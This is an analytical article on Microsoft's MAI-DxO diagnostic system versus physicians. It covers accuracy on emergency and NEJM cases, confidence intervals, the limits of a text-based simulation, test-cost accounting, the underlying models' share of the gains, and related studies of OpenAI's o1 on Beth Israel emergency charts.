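Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the 33.5-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians. If the Judge were wrong on emergency cases as often as it disagreed with physicians in 2025, about 4.5% of the time, and every error favored MAI-DxO, correcting those errors would lower the system's score by about 4.5 points. Problems with the Gatekeeper are harder to quantify, because a misleading answer early in a case can change everything the physician or AI does afterwards.

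### What a text conversation leaves out

In the transcript, MAI-DxO asks the woman to describe her main problems in her own words. Her reply includes "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "postprandial nausea," terms few patients use. Someone with orthopnea, which is breathlessness when lying flat, is more likely to say they've been sleeping badly, and the doctor has to work out why. The simulated patient also gives doses and approximate start dates for six medicines.

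Nori and colleagues deliberately had the Gatekeeper answer in clinical language, and they compare using it to pulling information out of a medical record. They contrast this with work on AMIE, a conversational system from Google that researchers also assessed on qualities such as empathy. Clinical answers make cases easier to run and score, but they also remove one of the harder parts of emergency medicine, where patients may be confused, drunk, frightened or in too much pain to give a clear history, and where a relative sometimes tells a different story.

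Examining a patient through text makes some findings harder to get and others easier. An emergency physician would notice the man's yellow eyes on walking in, and might judge from his color and breathing that he was seriously ill. In the simulation, the physician has to ask about these signs. But the Gatekeeper gives anyone who asks findings that take skill to detect, such as a faint heart murmur. If the treating doctor missed the murmur, it won't be in the file, and even a better examiner can't find it.

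The simulation describes images in text, so the physician reads that the bile duct is 11 millimeters wide but never sees the ultrasound. Real emergency physicians often look at a chest X-ray or a heart tracing themselves before a specialist has reported on it, and they sometimes misread it. The simulation leaves out those mistakes for both MAI-DxO and the physician, so it can't show how well MAI-DxO would read a scan. Nori and colleagues list images among the things to add in future.

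No time passes in the simulation either, so results come back at once, whether the order is for a blood count or a biopsy. In a hospital, blood cultures usually take a day or more, and an MRI may have to wait until morning. The preprint acknowledges that a practical system would need to consider such delays when someone is acutely ill, along with which tests are available and how risky or uncomfortable they are. A plan that depends on a slow test can work well in the simulation even if the result would come too late to help a patient whose blood pressure is falling. The physicians also had no time limit and no other patients waiting.

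The simulation also doesn't allow anyone to treat the patient. In practice, emergency doctors start treatment while they are still unsure of the diagnosis, and they learn from how the patient responds. If a breathless patient improves after a drug that clears fluid, heart failure becomes more likely. The man with cholangitis would get antibiotics long before anyone had seen the stone. In the simulation he goes untreated, but his condition doesn't worsen, however many questions the physician asks.

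These omissions don't all favor the same side. Instant results and unlimited time help everyone, and may help a tired human more than a machine. The physicians couldn't see or touch the patient or observe the patient's manner, as they do every day, whereas a language model working in text never had that information. Typing orders into a chat window is also unfamiliar to most doctors. On balance the format probably favors the AI, though the preprint doesn't show by how much. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft next plans to work with a US medical center and have real patients talk to the system directly, which should reveal more about the conversation itself.

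## Diagnostic accuracy compared with physicians

MAI-DxO reached the reference diagnosis in 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for physicians. This gap of 33.5 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. But most of the physicians were generalists, and each worked alone through a chat window, so the result does not show how MAI-DxO would compare with the hospital teams who normally care for such patients.

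| Case set | Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, 325 cases | MAI-DxO | 80.3% |
| Emergency, 325 cases | Physicians | 46.8% |
| NEJM, 304 cases | MAI-DxO | 83.2% |
| NEJM, 304 cases | Physicians, open-book | 36.1% |
| NEJM, 304 cases | Physicians, closed-book | 22.3% |

Most headlines were about the NEJM set. For example, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians. The same result sounds more dramatic when expressed as error rates, because the physicians were wrong 2.7 times as often as MAI-DxO (53.2% of cases versus 19.7%).

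### Who and what the study compared

The physicians came mainly from general practice and general internal medicine, according to 字母榜, which draws on the researchers' public manuscript, so few were probably emergency specialists. In the 2025 preprint, 17 of the 21 physicians worked in primary care. If the emergency group was similar, most of them would have known severe infection and heart failure well but rarely handled the first hours of either.

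字母榜 does not report how many physicians worked on the emergency cases or how many cases each attempted. Neither 字母榜 nor EconoTimes reports whether these physicians could look things up, although both give separate open-book and closed-book scores for the NEJM cases.

Whether the physicians could consult references matters a good deal for this comparison. On the NEJM cases, open-book physicians scored 13.8 points higher than closed-book ones. If the 46.8% is a closed-book score and references would have helped by the same amount, the physicians could have reached about 61%, and the gap would shrink to about 20 points. The benefit would probably be smaller, because doctors gain less from reading about a disease they know well, such as pneumonia, than about one they have never seen. If the 46.8% is an open-book score, the physicians missed more than half of the cases even with references.

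The version of MAI-DxO matters less. 字母榜 does not say which model or operating mode produced the emergency result. On the NEJM set, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 scored 83.2% and a budget-limited version scored 80.9%. A similar change of mode might move the emergency result by two or three points, which is small compared with the gap to the physicians.

Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results would slightly overstate the system's accuracy. If ten equally accurate versions each diagnosed 325 cases independently, the highest score would be about three percentage points above their true accuracy on average. The real effect would be smaller, because versions that share the same cases, and often the same underlying model, tend to make the same mistakes.

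### How precise the two scores are

An accuracy of 80.3% on 325 cases means about 261 correct answers and 64 wrong ones. The usual formula for a simple 95% interval is:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of cases)

The square root comes to 0.022, so the interval is 80.3% plus or minus 4.3 points, or roughly 76% to 85%.

This interval treats the 325 cases as a random sample from a larger pool of similar cases, so it covers only sampling variation. It doesn't account for a different hospital, a different way of choosing records, or variation between runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same case.

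The physicians' score is harder to estimate precisely. If 325 separate physicians had each diagnosed one case, 46.8% would mean 152 correct answers, and the same formula would give an interval of about 41% to 52%. In practice, each physician works through many cases, so the score also depends on who took part. A study that happened to recruit two or three unusually good diagnosticians would report a higher score on the same cases. Scores varied among the 21 physicians in the 2025 preprint, who averaged 19.9%, while the best scored 41%.

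Suppose ten physicians shared the emergency cases equally, and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points. The choice of physicians would then add slightly more uncertainty than the choice of cases, and the combined interval would widen to roughly 39% to 55%. Its upper end would still be more than 20 points below the lower end of MAI-DxO's interval. For chance to explain the gap, the standard error of the physicians' score would have to be about 17 points, six times what the simple formula gives, and almost no plausible group of physicians would produce a standard error that large.

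The comparison also depends on whether MAI-DxO and the physicians diagnosed the same cases. In the preprint, the physicians saw only 56 of the 304 NEJM cases. If the physicians attempted 100 randomly chosen emergency cases, for example, MAI-DxO's score on them would very likely fall between 74% and 87%. A random subset could therefore shift the gap by several points but not remove it.

The comparison would be more of a concern if the physicians' 100 cases had been hand-picked. In the extreme case, all 64 of MAI-DxO's errors could be among those cases, and its accuracy on them would be 36%. There is no sign of anything like this, but a better comparison would use MAI-DxO's accuracy on exactly the cases the physicians attempted, with an interval that accounts for variation among both cases and physicians.

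### Why the gap is smaller than on the NEJM cases

Against open-book physicians, MAI-DxO led by 47.1 points on the NEJM set and by 33.5 on the emergency set. About four-fifths of the change came from the physicians, who scored 10.7 points higher on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO scored 2.9 points lower, which could easily be chance: the 95% interval for that difference runs from a drop of about 9 points to a gain of about 3. (If the emergency physicians were closed-book, they did 24.5 points better than their NEJM counterparts.)

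The physicians' improvement would make sense if the emergency cases involved more familiar diseases. MAI-DxO's lack of improvement is more surprising, because a system that solves 83% of the hardest cases in a leading journal might be expected to score 90% or more if these cases were easier.

Errors in the reference diagnoses could be holding it back, because they make correct answers fail. If some share of the reference diagnoses, *e*, is wrong and nobody happens to repeat the mistakes, then:

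observed accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − *e*)

If MAI-DxO's true accuracy were 95%, about 15% of the reference diagnoses would have to be wrong for its measured accuracy to be 80.3%. That error rate is high but conceivable for hospital records. The same correction would raise the physicians' accuracy from 46.8% to about 55% and widen the gap from 33.5 points to about 40. Random errors in the records therefore cannot have created MAI-DxO's lead, because they reduce it.

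Errors in the reference diagnoses can't account for the whole difference between the two sets. About 29% of the reference diagnoses would have to be wrong to reduce a true gap of 47.1 points to 33.5. A perfect diagnostician would then score only about 71%, but MAI-DxO scored 80.3%.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that neither MAI-DxO nor the physicians compared with it repeat the treating doctors' mistakes. If the slant in the treating doctors' notes led MAI-DxO to repeat those mistakes more often than the physicians did, errors in the records would favor MAI-DxO. Independent specialists could check for this by reviewing a sample of the full records without seeing the discharge diagnosis.

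Missing information, like wrong reference diagnoses, would lower both scores. If the file lacked the detail that settled a case, and the Gatekeeper's invented results did not replace it, MAI-DxO and the physicians could do little more than guess. This might partly explain why MAI-DxO did not score higher, but not why the physicians did so much worse with access to the same file.

Strict grading is a more plausible explanation for the physicians' low score. A generalist may be content with a broad answer such as "sepsis", which fails, whereas a language model tends to specify the cause and site. But if physicians had attempted every case once, they would have failed 173, and 109 of those answers (63%) would have to become passes for them to match MAI-DxO, even if none of its 64 failures did. The full spread of grades from 1 to 5 would show how many answers were close. If the physicians' failures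 were mostly 3s rather than 1s and 2s, much of the gap would reflect how completely people name a disease.

The two sets may also be difficult in different ways. NEJM cases are hard for people largely because the diseases are rare. A doctor may never have seen a particular one, whereas a language model's training text describes thousands. Hospital records have less detailed notes and patients with several illnesses at once, which makes them difficult for a language model too. On this account, the physicians did better on the hospital cases because they knew the diseases, and MAI-DxO's score stayed about the same because rarity had never been its main problem. This explanation fits the scores better than any of the others alone, but nobody has tested it directly.

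In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, an article about the 2025 preprint, The Stack asked whether MAI-DxO was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", meaning rare diseases rather than common ones. The emergency result partly answers that question. A system that could recognize only rare diseases would hardly have scored 80.3% on hospital patients, so MAI-DxO can evidently recognize common ones. The result doesn't show whether it also diagnoses rare diseases in people who don't have them, which would need to be tested on patients who are well.

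### Why the physicians missed more than half

Doctors in real emergency departments seem to do far better than 46.8%. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker et al., 2022), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimated that 5.7% of US emergency visits, or about 7.4 million a year, end in a misdiagnosis.

The American College of Emergency Physicians and other professional bodies disputed the review. They objected to applying its overall error rate, which came from three studies of 1,758 patients in total in Canada, Spain and Switzerland, to every emergency department in the US. They also argued that the review reflected a misunderstanding of emergency medicine, where the first task is to find and treat immediate danger, and a final diagnosis can often wait.

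The dispute is about whether the true rate is somewhat higher or lower than 5.7%, and even double that would be far below 53.2%. But the two percentages measure different things. Emergency visits include many sprains, cuts and sore throats, which doctors rarely misdiagnose, and the simulation had none of these.

The Swiss study by Hautz and colleagues (2019) is a closer match. It followed 755 patients admitted to a university hospital through its emergency department and compared their admission and discharge diagnoses, which differed substantially in 12.3% of cases. These patients, like those in Microsoft's emergency set, were ill enough to stay in hospital, and the later diagnosis served as the standard. Yet the physicians in Microsoft's simulation were wrong more than four times as often.

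Several differences probably contribute to this, and they don't all mean that the physicians in the simulation performed badly:

- The Swiss doctors could see and examine their patients, and could ask a colleague.
- They worked in emergency medicine every day. Microsoft's physicians mostly did not.
- Hautz and colleagues counted only substantial differences, while Microsoft's Judge also fails an answer that names an effect of the disease without its cause.
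- The doctors on the ward knew what the emergency department had concluded and may have carried some of its diagnoses forward unchanged. This would make the emergency doctors look more accurate than they were.

In another study, physicians who diagnosed emergency patients from written information also did much worse than 12.3% suggests. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that they gave a correct or nearly correct answer in 55% of cases. The method was different, so the comparison is rough, but it makes Microsoft's 46.8% less surprising. It suggests that doctors may be much less accurate when they work from text without seeing the patient.

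The 46.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often doctors correctly diagnose emergency patients. The figure of "1.7 times as accurate as physicians" applies only to physicians working under these conditions, which probably favor a language model.

### The 64 cases that MAI-DxO missed

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but some errors are much more dangerous than others. Mistaking a heart attack for indigestion could kill the patient, while confusing two kinds of pneumonia might only mean a change of antibiotic. Two systems that each miss 64 cases could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on which cases they miss.

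字母榜 and EconoTimes don't break down errors by disease. A breakdown would also help in interpreting the physicians' results. If they made most of their errors on uncommon conditions that had ended up in the set, the result would resemble the NEJM one on a smaller scale. If they often missed heart failure and kidney infections, the simulation would more likely be the cause, because generalists diagnose both regularly.

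With only 325 cases, accuracy broken down by diagnosis would be imprecise. If 20 patients had pneumonia and MAI-DxO diagnosed 16 correctly, its accuracy on pneumonia would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. For a disease with five cases, the figure would be almost useless. Grouping errors by severity would probably be more informative. Researchers could count how often MAI-DxO and the physicians each missed a condition that needs treatment within hours, and how often a wrong diagnosis would still have led to the right treatment.

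### Lone generalists as the comparison

Microsoft's researchers write in the *Science* paper that their comparison does not establish that MAI-DxO is better than specialists, medical teams or doctors in real practice. Press coverage of the complex cases often repeated this point. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account based on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the study did not include the specialists or teams who normally handle cases like the NEJM ones.

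A primary care doctor typing questions alone is also a poor stand-in for the doctors who diagnosed the emergency cases. A generalist can diagnose most pneumonias without a specialist, but these patients were in a teaching hospital, where emergency doctors, ward doctors, radiologists and often a specialist all contributed to the diagnosis.

The study's design also prevents a fair comparison between MAI-DxO and the hospital team. The reference diagnosis probably comes from the discharge summary. If so, the team at Beth Israel scores 100% by definition, and MAI-DxO gets no credit for disagreeing, even if it was right and the hospital was wrong. The results would then mean that MAI-DxO reached the same conclusion as the hospital team 80.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% for a lone physician. The system's score is still impressive, but it cannot show that MAI-DxO would have improved these patients'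 care.

There is still a reasonable case for comparing the system with generalists. Dominic King of Microsoft AI told TechCrunch, according to Сизов, that the biggest problem in providing care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. Many patients see a generalist first, and some wait months for a specialist or never see one. For them, the realistic alternative is a lone generalist, and a system that beats one could be useful even if it falls short of a specialist team. This argument applies better to a rural clinic than to the large Boston hospital where the emergency cases came from.

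Comparing five simulated doctors with one real one seems less unfair than it sounds, since one language model plays all five roles. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's commentary, attributes most of the performance to the underlying models. On the NEJM cases, GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a plain prompt and no panel, far above the physicians.

Real teams of physicians might close much of the gap with MAI-DxO. If three physicians each had a 46.8% chance of solving a case, and their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would find the answer 85% of the time. This is a best case, because doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases and a team has to recognize the right suggestion. Still, a large lead over individuals does not imply even a modest lead over a team. Only a study that included teams could show whether MAI-DxO outperforms them.

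A physician working with MAI-DxO would be another useful comparison, since hospitals are more likely to use such a system as an aid than as a replacement. The potential benefit depends on how often physicians solve the cases that MAI-DxO misses. Suppose again that physicians attempted all 325 cases once and solved 152. If they solved none of the 64 that MAI-DxO missed, they would have no correct diagnoses to add. If the errors were unrelated, physicians would have solved about 30 of the 64, and at least one of the two would have been right in about 90% of cases. A physician would still have to know when to overrule the system, which is difficult when it is usually right.

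The researchers plan to test how well MAI-DxO can triage real patients (judge who needs care first) in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. They will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Unlike the physicians in the simulation, these physicians should be able to see the patients.

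## Test costs, questions asked and the contribution of the underlying model

On the NEJM cases, MAI-DxO's most accurate reported mode cost 15% more per case than physicians who could use references. A version with a spending limit cost 53% less than those physicians and was 2.3 points less accurate than the top mode. 字母榜 reports these figures but gives no costs for the emergency cases. The NEJM results suggest that the underlying model accounts for most of MAI-DxO's lead in accuracy, while the panel of simulated doctors mainly lowers costs.

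### Pricing a simulated patient

The simulation charges for visits and tests. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues priced a visit at $300, which covers any number of consecutive questions about the history or physical examination. Ordering a test ends the visit, so asking more questions afterwards presumably starts a new one.

A language model converts each free-text test order into one or more Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, the standard US billing codes for medical procedures. Software then looks up the codes in a 2023 price table that a large US health system published under a federal price transparency rule. A language model estimates the price when an order matches no code, which happens for fewer than 2% of orders.

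The bill below is for the fictional man with an infected bile duct from the earlier example. It uses the study's visit charge and made-up test prices.

| Step | CPT code | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the pain, and examination findings | none | $300 |
| Complete blood count | 85025 | $50 |
| Liver panel | 80076 | $80 |
| More questions, after the blood results | none | $300 |
| Ultrasound of the abdomen | 76700 | $600 |
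| Total | | $1,330 |

A physician who asked every question before ordering the blood tests would have paid $1,030. Neither total would matter much if the physician then ordered an MRI scan at, say, $2,000, because a few scans and procedures can easily cost more than everything else combined.

The software found a relevant code 98% of the time, but some of those codes could still be wrong. An abdominal ultrasound, for instance, has different codes and prices for complete and limited examinations. Small errors like this should mostly average out over hundreds of cases.

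The 2026 version still has a separate costing step, which Nori and colleagues tell benchmark users to run after the diagnoses are complete. 박 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft is also giving researchers the cost-estimation algorithm. Anyone with access to the emergency cases can therefore estimate their costs, and could use another hospital's price list instead.

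### Costs on the NEJM cases

The first three columns below come from 字母榜's account of the researchers' public manuscript. The last column is the cost per case divided by the accuracy.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, open-book | 36.1% | $4,725 | $13,100 |
| GPT-5 as baseline model | 78.9% | $8,409 | $10,700 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 | $6,500 |
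| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | $2,800 |

Even the more expensive mode of MAI-DxO cost half as much per correct diagnosis as the physicians did. This measure favors whoever is most accurate, because it treats money spent on a wrong diagnosis as wasted. A physician who got the answer wrong may still have ruled out several dangerous conditions, and a specialist could have used the test results.

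Nori and colleagues compare systems using a cost-accuracy frontier. An option is off the frontier if another is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and better on one. In this table, only the two versions of MAI-DxO are on the frontier. The budgeted version was cheaper and more accurate than both the physicians and GPT-5 alone. The unbudgeted version didn't beat the physicians on both measures, because it cost $705 more per case.

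Moving from the budgeted to the unbudgeted version would add about $319,000 in test costs per 100 patients and yield only 2.3 more correct diagnoses, or roughly $139,000 for each one. The difference in accuracy is only seven of the 304 cases, so it could be due to chance. A hospital would have good reason to start with the budgeted version, unless the additional diagnoses were for diseases that kill quickly.

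However, low spending isn't always a sign of good judgment. In 2025, the language models that spent least with a plain prompt were also the least accurate. They considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests needed to check for the right one. The preprint calls this a false economy. The better models reached 70% to 79% accuracy and spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case. Physicians who spent more also tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was weaker.

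### The claim of half to a third

According to IT之家, Microsoft says MAI-DxO costs only half, or even a third, as much as physicians. 박 describes the saving as relative to "existing systems," which could mean other AI. Neither report specifies which cases or mode the claim refers to.

On the NEJM cases, the budgeted version cost $2,241, which is 47% of the $4,725 for open-book physicians. "Half the cost" is therefore accurate for that version but not for the one that scored 83.2%. An advertisement that claimed both "83% accurate" and "half the cost" would be combining results from two modes.

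"A third" would require a cost of about $1,575 on the same comparison, lower than either MAI-DxO cost in the table. A tighter budget might achieve that with some loss of accuracy, or "a third" might come from the emergency cases.

If Microsoft meant other AI systems, the NEJM figures fit the claim only loosely. The budgeted version cost 27% as much as GPT-5 alone, and the unbudgeted version cost 65% as much.

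MAI-DxO's cost advantage over physicians looks much larger than it did in 2025, when Microsoft claimed a saving of 20%. Little of the change came from MAI-DxO, whose budgeted version's test costs fell from $2,396 to $2,241 in 2026. The physicians' average rose from $2,963 to $4,725. The 2025 group worked closed-book on 56 of the cases, while the 2026 figure is for an open-book group. Access to references made the comparison of accuracy fairer, but it may also have made MAI-DxO look cheaper by prompting physicians to consider, and test for, more diseases.

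### What the prices leave out

The dollar totals are rough, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. US prices vary by region, hospital and insurer, and a price list doesn't separately account for a doctor's time writing up results, machine maintenance or a patient's travel.

The overall price level has little effect on the comparison, though. If every test really cost half its listed price, and each case involved one visit, the budgeted version would cost about $1,270 and the physicians about $2,510. The budgeted version would then cost 51% as much as the physicians, instead of 47%. Errors in relative prices could distort the comparison more. If the list overpriced scans compared with blood tests, for example, whoever ordered more scans would look too expensive.

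An American emergency visit usually costs far more than $300 once the hospital adds its own fees. If MAI-DxO's and the physicians' bills were both $2,000 higher, MAI-DxO would still save $2,484 per patient, but its bill would be 63% of the physicians' instead of 47%.

Money is also a poor proxy for other burdens of a test, such as risk and delay. A needle biopsy and a scan might have similar prices, but only the biopsy can cause bleeding. If a cheap blood test takes three days, an extra night in hospital waiting for the result might cost more than the test.

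The simulation also omits much of the spending on repeat tests, which matters for emergency patients. Doctors often measure a marker of heart damage on arrival and again a few hours later, because a change between the two results can reveal a heart attack. They also repeat blurred scans. The simulation involves fewer repeats because no time passes and the Gatekeeper supplies a usable result on request. This probably lowers everyone's costs, but its effect on the comparison is hard to guess.

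The costs counted also exclude any care after the diagnosis. Missing a heart attack could lead to weeks of expensive care, and a wrong diagnosis of cancer could lead to surgery. A system that makes fewer errors should avoid some of this spending, which would favor MAI-DxO. A system that investigated harmless abnormalities in healthy people would spend more, but neither set of cases includes healthy people, so neither can be used to measure that extra spending.

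### Questions before tests

MAI-DxO asked an average of 25.5 questions before ordering its first test, while physicians asked 5.6. The physicians' average is close to the 6.6 questions per case that physicians asked on the NEJM set in 2025, which is weak evidence that both averages may describe that set. Emergency patients with more familiar illnesses might need fewer questions.

Asking questions before ordering tests can save money. In the hand-sanitizer case from 2025, one well-chosen question helped keep MAI-DxO's costs below a quarter of the baseline model's. The preprint describes asking first as a habit of the panel. Dr. Stewardship, the role that monitors spending, made the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less, particularly by asking the patient, and seldom rejected an expensive test outright.

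But the pricing rules also make long questioning unusually attractive. A visit costs $300 whether it includes five questions or 25, so MAI-DxO's additional 20 questions were free. Physicians had to type each question and wait for the reply, though they also had no financial reason to ask fewer. In 2025, they averaged about 12 minutes per case for nearly 14 questions and tests, which suggests that they worked quickly.

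The simulated patient is also ideal for this approach because the Gatekeeper never tires of questions and, if the file lacks an answer, invents one that fits the case. A real patient with severe abdominal pain might answer only ten questions before asking for the doctor. Relatives, interpreters and confusion would slow the questioning further. The saving from questioning would therefore probably be smaller in a real emergency department.

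Computer time costs a hospital very little. If patients could answer MAI-DxO's questions in the waiting room, doctors might begin with a much fuller history than they usually have time to take. That would be an advantage over a rushed physician, provided patients were well enough to answer and the doctor had time to read the result.

### How much comes from the underlying model

The table compares two OpenAI models on the NEJM cases, first with a plain prompt and then with the full panel and no spending limit.

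| Underlying model | Baseline: accuracy and cost | With MAI-DxO: accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 |
| GPT-5 (2026) | 78.9%, $8,409 | 83.2%, $5,430 |

GPT-5 alone led the open-book physicians by 42.8 points, about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over them. IT之家 likewise attributes most of the improvement in diagnosis in the study to stronger underlying models, and says the panel adds to it.

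The newest models don't account for all of that improvement, though. Baseline accuracy rose by 29 points from GPT-4o to o3, but by only 0.3 points from o3 to GPT-5. Perhaps the remaining cases are extremely hard, or the Judge rejects some reasonable answers to them. If Microsoft changed the Gatekeeper or the Judge between versions, the two rows aren't strictly comparable. IT之家 gives no separate score for GPT-5.5, so its report doesn't show whether accuracy rose further with that model.

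The panel's 4.3-point gain with GPT-5 amounts to 13 more correct cases out of 304. Whether a gain of that size could be luck depends on how many cases changed in each direction. For the 2025 results, Nori and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which works as follows:

1. For each case, record whether the baseline model and MAI-DxO were right.
2. Swap the two results at random, as if by a coin toss for each case, and recalculate MAI-DxO's gain.
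3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled gain is at least as large as the real one.

Cases that MAI-DxO and GPT-5 alone both solved, or both missed, don't affect the comparison. Suppose MAI-DxO solved 17 cases that GPT-5 alone missed, and missed four that GPT-5 alone solved. A net gain of 13 or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 27, the net gain would be the same, but one at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. 字母榜 reports only the overall scores, which are consistent with either set of counts.

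The second possibility would also matter to patients. A panel that corrected 40 diagnoses but introduced 27 new errors would be a much less dependable safeguard than one that corrected 17 and introduced four, even though both would have the same accuracy.

The panel's effect on cost is larger and more consistent. It cut the average bill by 40% with o3 and by 35% with GPT-5. The saving with o3 was highly statistically significant.

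Part of this saving may come from telling the model to be economical. The plain prompt from 2025 tells the model to order enough tests and ask enough questions to reach a diagnosis but doesn't mention money, whereas MAI-DxO's prompt includes a role devoted to saving it. A useful additional control would be to add one sentence to the plain prompt asking the model to avoid unnecessary tests. If GPT-5's test costs then fell from $8,409 to around $5,500, little of the saving could be attributed to the five roles.

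Language models seem to order too much in other settings too. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians. On the NEJM cases, GPT-5 alone cost 1.8 times as much as open-book physicians. The ratios measure different things, but both suggest that a hospital using a general model for diagnosis would need some control on spending, whether a panel or something simpler.

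For the emergency set, 字母榜 and IT之家 give no baseline scores for any model, so the panel's contribution to the 80.3% score can only be estimated. If the panel added 4.3 points there too, the baseline model would have scored 76%, 29 points above the physicians. If it added 11 points, its average gain across models in 2025, the baseline would have scored about 69%, 22 points above them. The underlying model therefore very likely accounts for most of the lead over physicians on the emergency cases as well.

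The panel could help more or less with these patients than with the NEJM ones. When a disease is common, the first guess is more often right, so an objector has less to correct. But many hospital patients have several illnesses at once, and a model that settles on the first one it finds could miss the rest.

### The scurvy case

字母榜's retelling of the scurvy case from the *Science* paper shows how the panel can help when the first guess is wrong. 字母榜 describes the encounter as a simulation based on a past case and doesn't say which set of cases it came from, so the example can't be counted as evidence about emergency patients.

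In that case, MAI-DxO found scurvy, whereas GPT-5 on its own had pursued nerve disease. Nerve disease could explain the patient's weak legs but not the bleeding gums, and Dr. Challenger is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The researchers found similar errors in other cases, where GPT-5 and o3, working alone, sometimes kept an initial diagnosis after the evidence had turned against it.

The case also illustrates a difference in how the baseline model and the panel choose tests. In 2025, Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, without asking which test would reduce the uncertainty most for its price. A simplified version of the scurvy patient, with invented numbers, makes the distinction clearer. Suppose scurvy and a nerve disease are equally likely, and the physician can afford one test:

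| | Nerve study, $600 | Vitamin C level, $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an abnormal result in nerve disease | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an abnormal result in scurvy | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of scurvy after an abnormal result | 43% | 90% |
| Probability of scurvy after a normal result | 67% | 5% |
| Chance of choosing the right disease after the test | 60% | 92.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after each result. For an abnormal vitamin C result, the calculation is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. The nerve study is a sensible test for someone with weak legs, but it raises the chance of a correct choice only from 50% to 60%, because the result is often abnormal in both diseases. The vitamin C test raises that chance to 92.5% and costs a tenth as much.

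This calculation works only if scurvy is already on the list. GPT-5 surely had the medical knowledge to recognize it, since MAI-DxO ran on general models of the same kind and had no separate store of medical facts. The panel's contribution was to keep searching for a diagnosis that explained all the symptoms.

### Models from other companies

MAI-DxO is designed to work with any sufficiently capable language model. Its developers built it mainly with GPT-4.1, and in 2025 they also tried it with the Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. The unbudgeted panel significantly improved accuracy for every model tested except o3 and o4-mini. It may have helped weaker models most because it made them keep a list of possible diseases and choose tests systematically, which stronger models already do fairly well on their own.

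Nori and colleagues argue that this flexibility could spare hospitals from having to "version chase" each new model. It is useful if a supplier withdraws a model or raises its price. But hospitals still have a strong reason to replace an old model with a much better one, because moving from GPT-4o to o3 raised baseline accuracy far more than adding the panel did on average. A hospital that kept its panel but never changed the underlying model could miss most of the available improvement. Each change of model would require new checks on accuracy and spending.

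## Other studies of AI diagnosis in emergency patients

AI systems have also outscored physicians in two recent tests that used emergency patients' records. A language model read real hospital charts in one test, and an AI agent worked in a simulated record system in the other. Both tests, like Microsoft's, used patients from Beth Israel. In an early trial in a working emergency department, however, doctors used the AI tool less as their shifts went on, and patients' stays were no shorter.

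### Reading real charts

The 55% score mentioned earlier, for physicians diagnosing emergency patients from written information, comes from a study of OpenAI's o1 that *Science* published on 30 April 2026. The study used the records of 76 Beth Israel patients, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, at triage, o1 was right or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians.

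Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier preprint of the study, describe the method. They picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period, all of whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They then took what the chart contained at three points:

- At triage, the chart had the nurse's note, the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the first vital signs, the urgency score and a presumptive diagnosis.
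- After the emergency physician's assessment, it also had the history, examination, blood results, imaging reports and the physician's reasoning.
- On admission, it had the ward or intensive care team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

At each point, o1 and two senior internists each wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers cut to five. None of them could ask questions or order tests. Two other internists graded the lists from 0 to 5. A list passed if it scored 4 or 5, which meant it contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

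The graders did not know who had written each list. Software had reduced the lists to disease names and spelled out abbreviations, so that a doctor's "PE" and the model's "pulmonary embolism" looked the same. When asked to guess whether a human or an AI had written a list, both graders answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

The preprint gives scores for all three stages, based on 79 patients, so its triage figures differ slightly from those in *Science*.

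| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 points at triage to 4 on admission. Its lead over the other physician widened slightly between those two stages but fell overall, from 18 points to 11.

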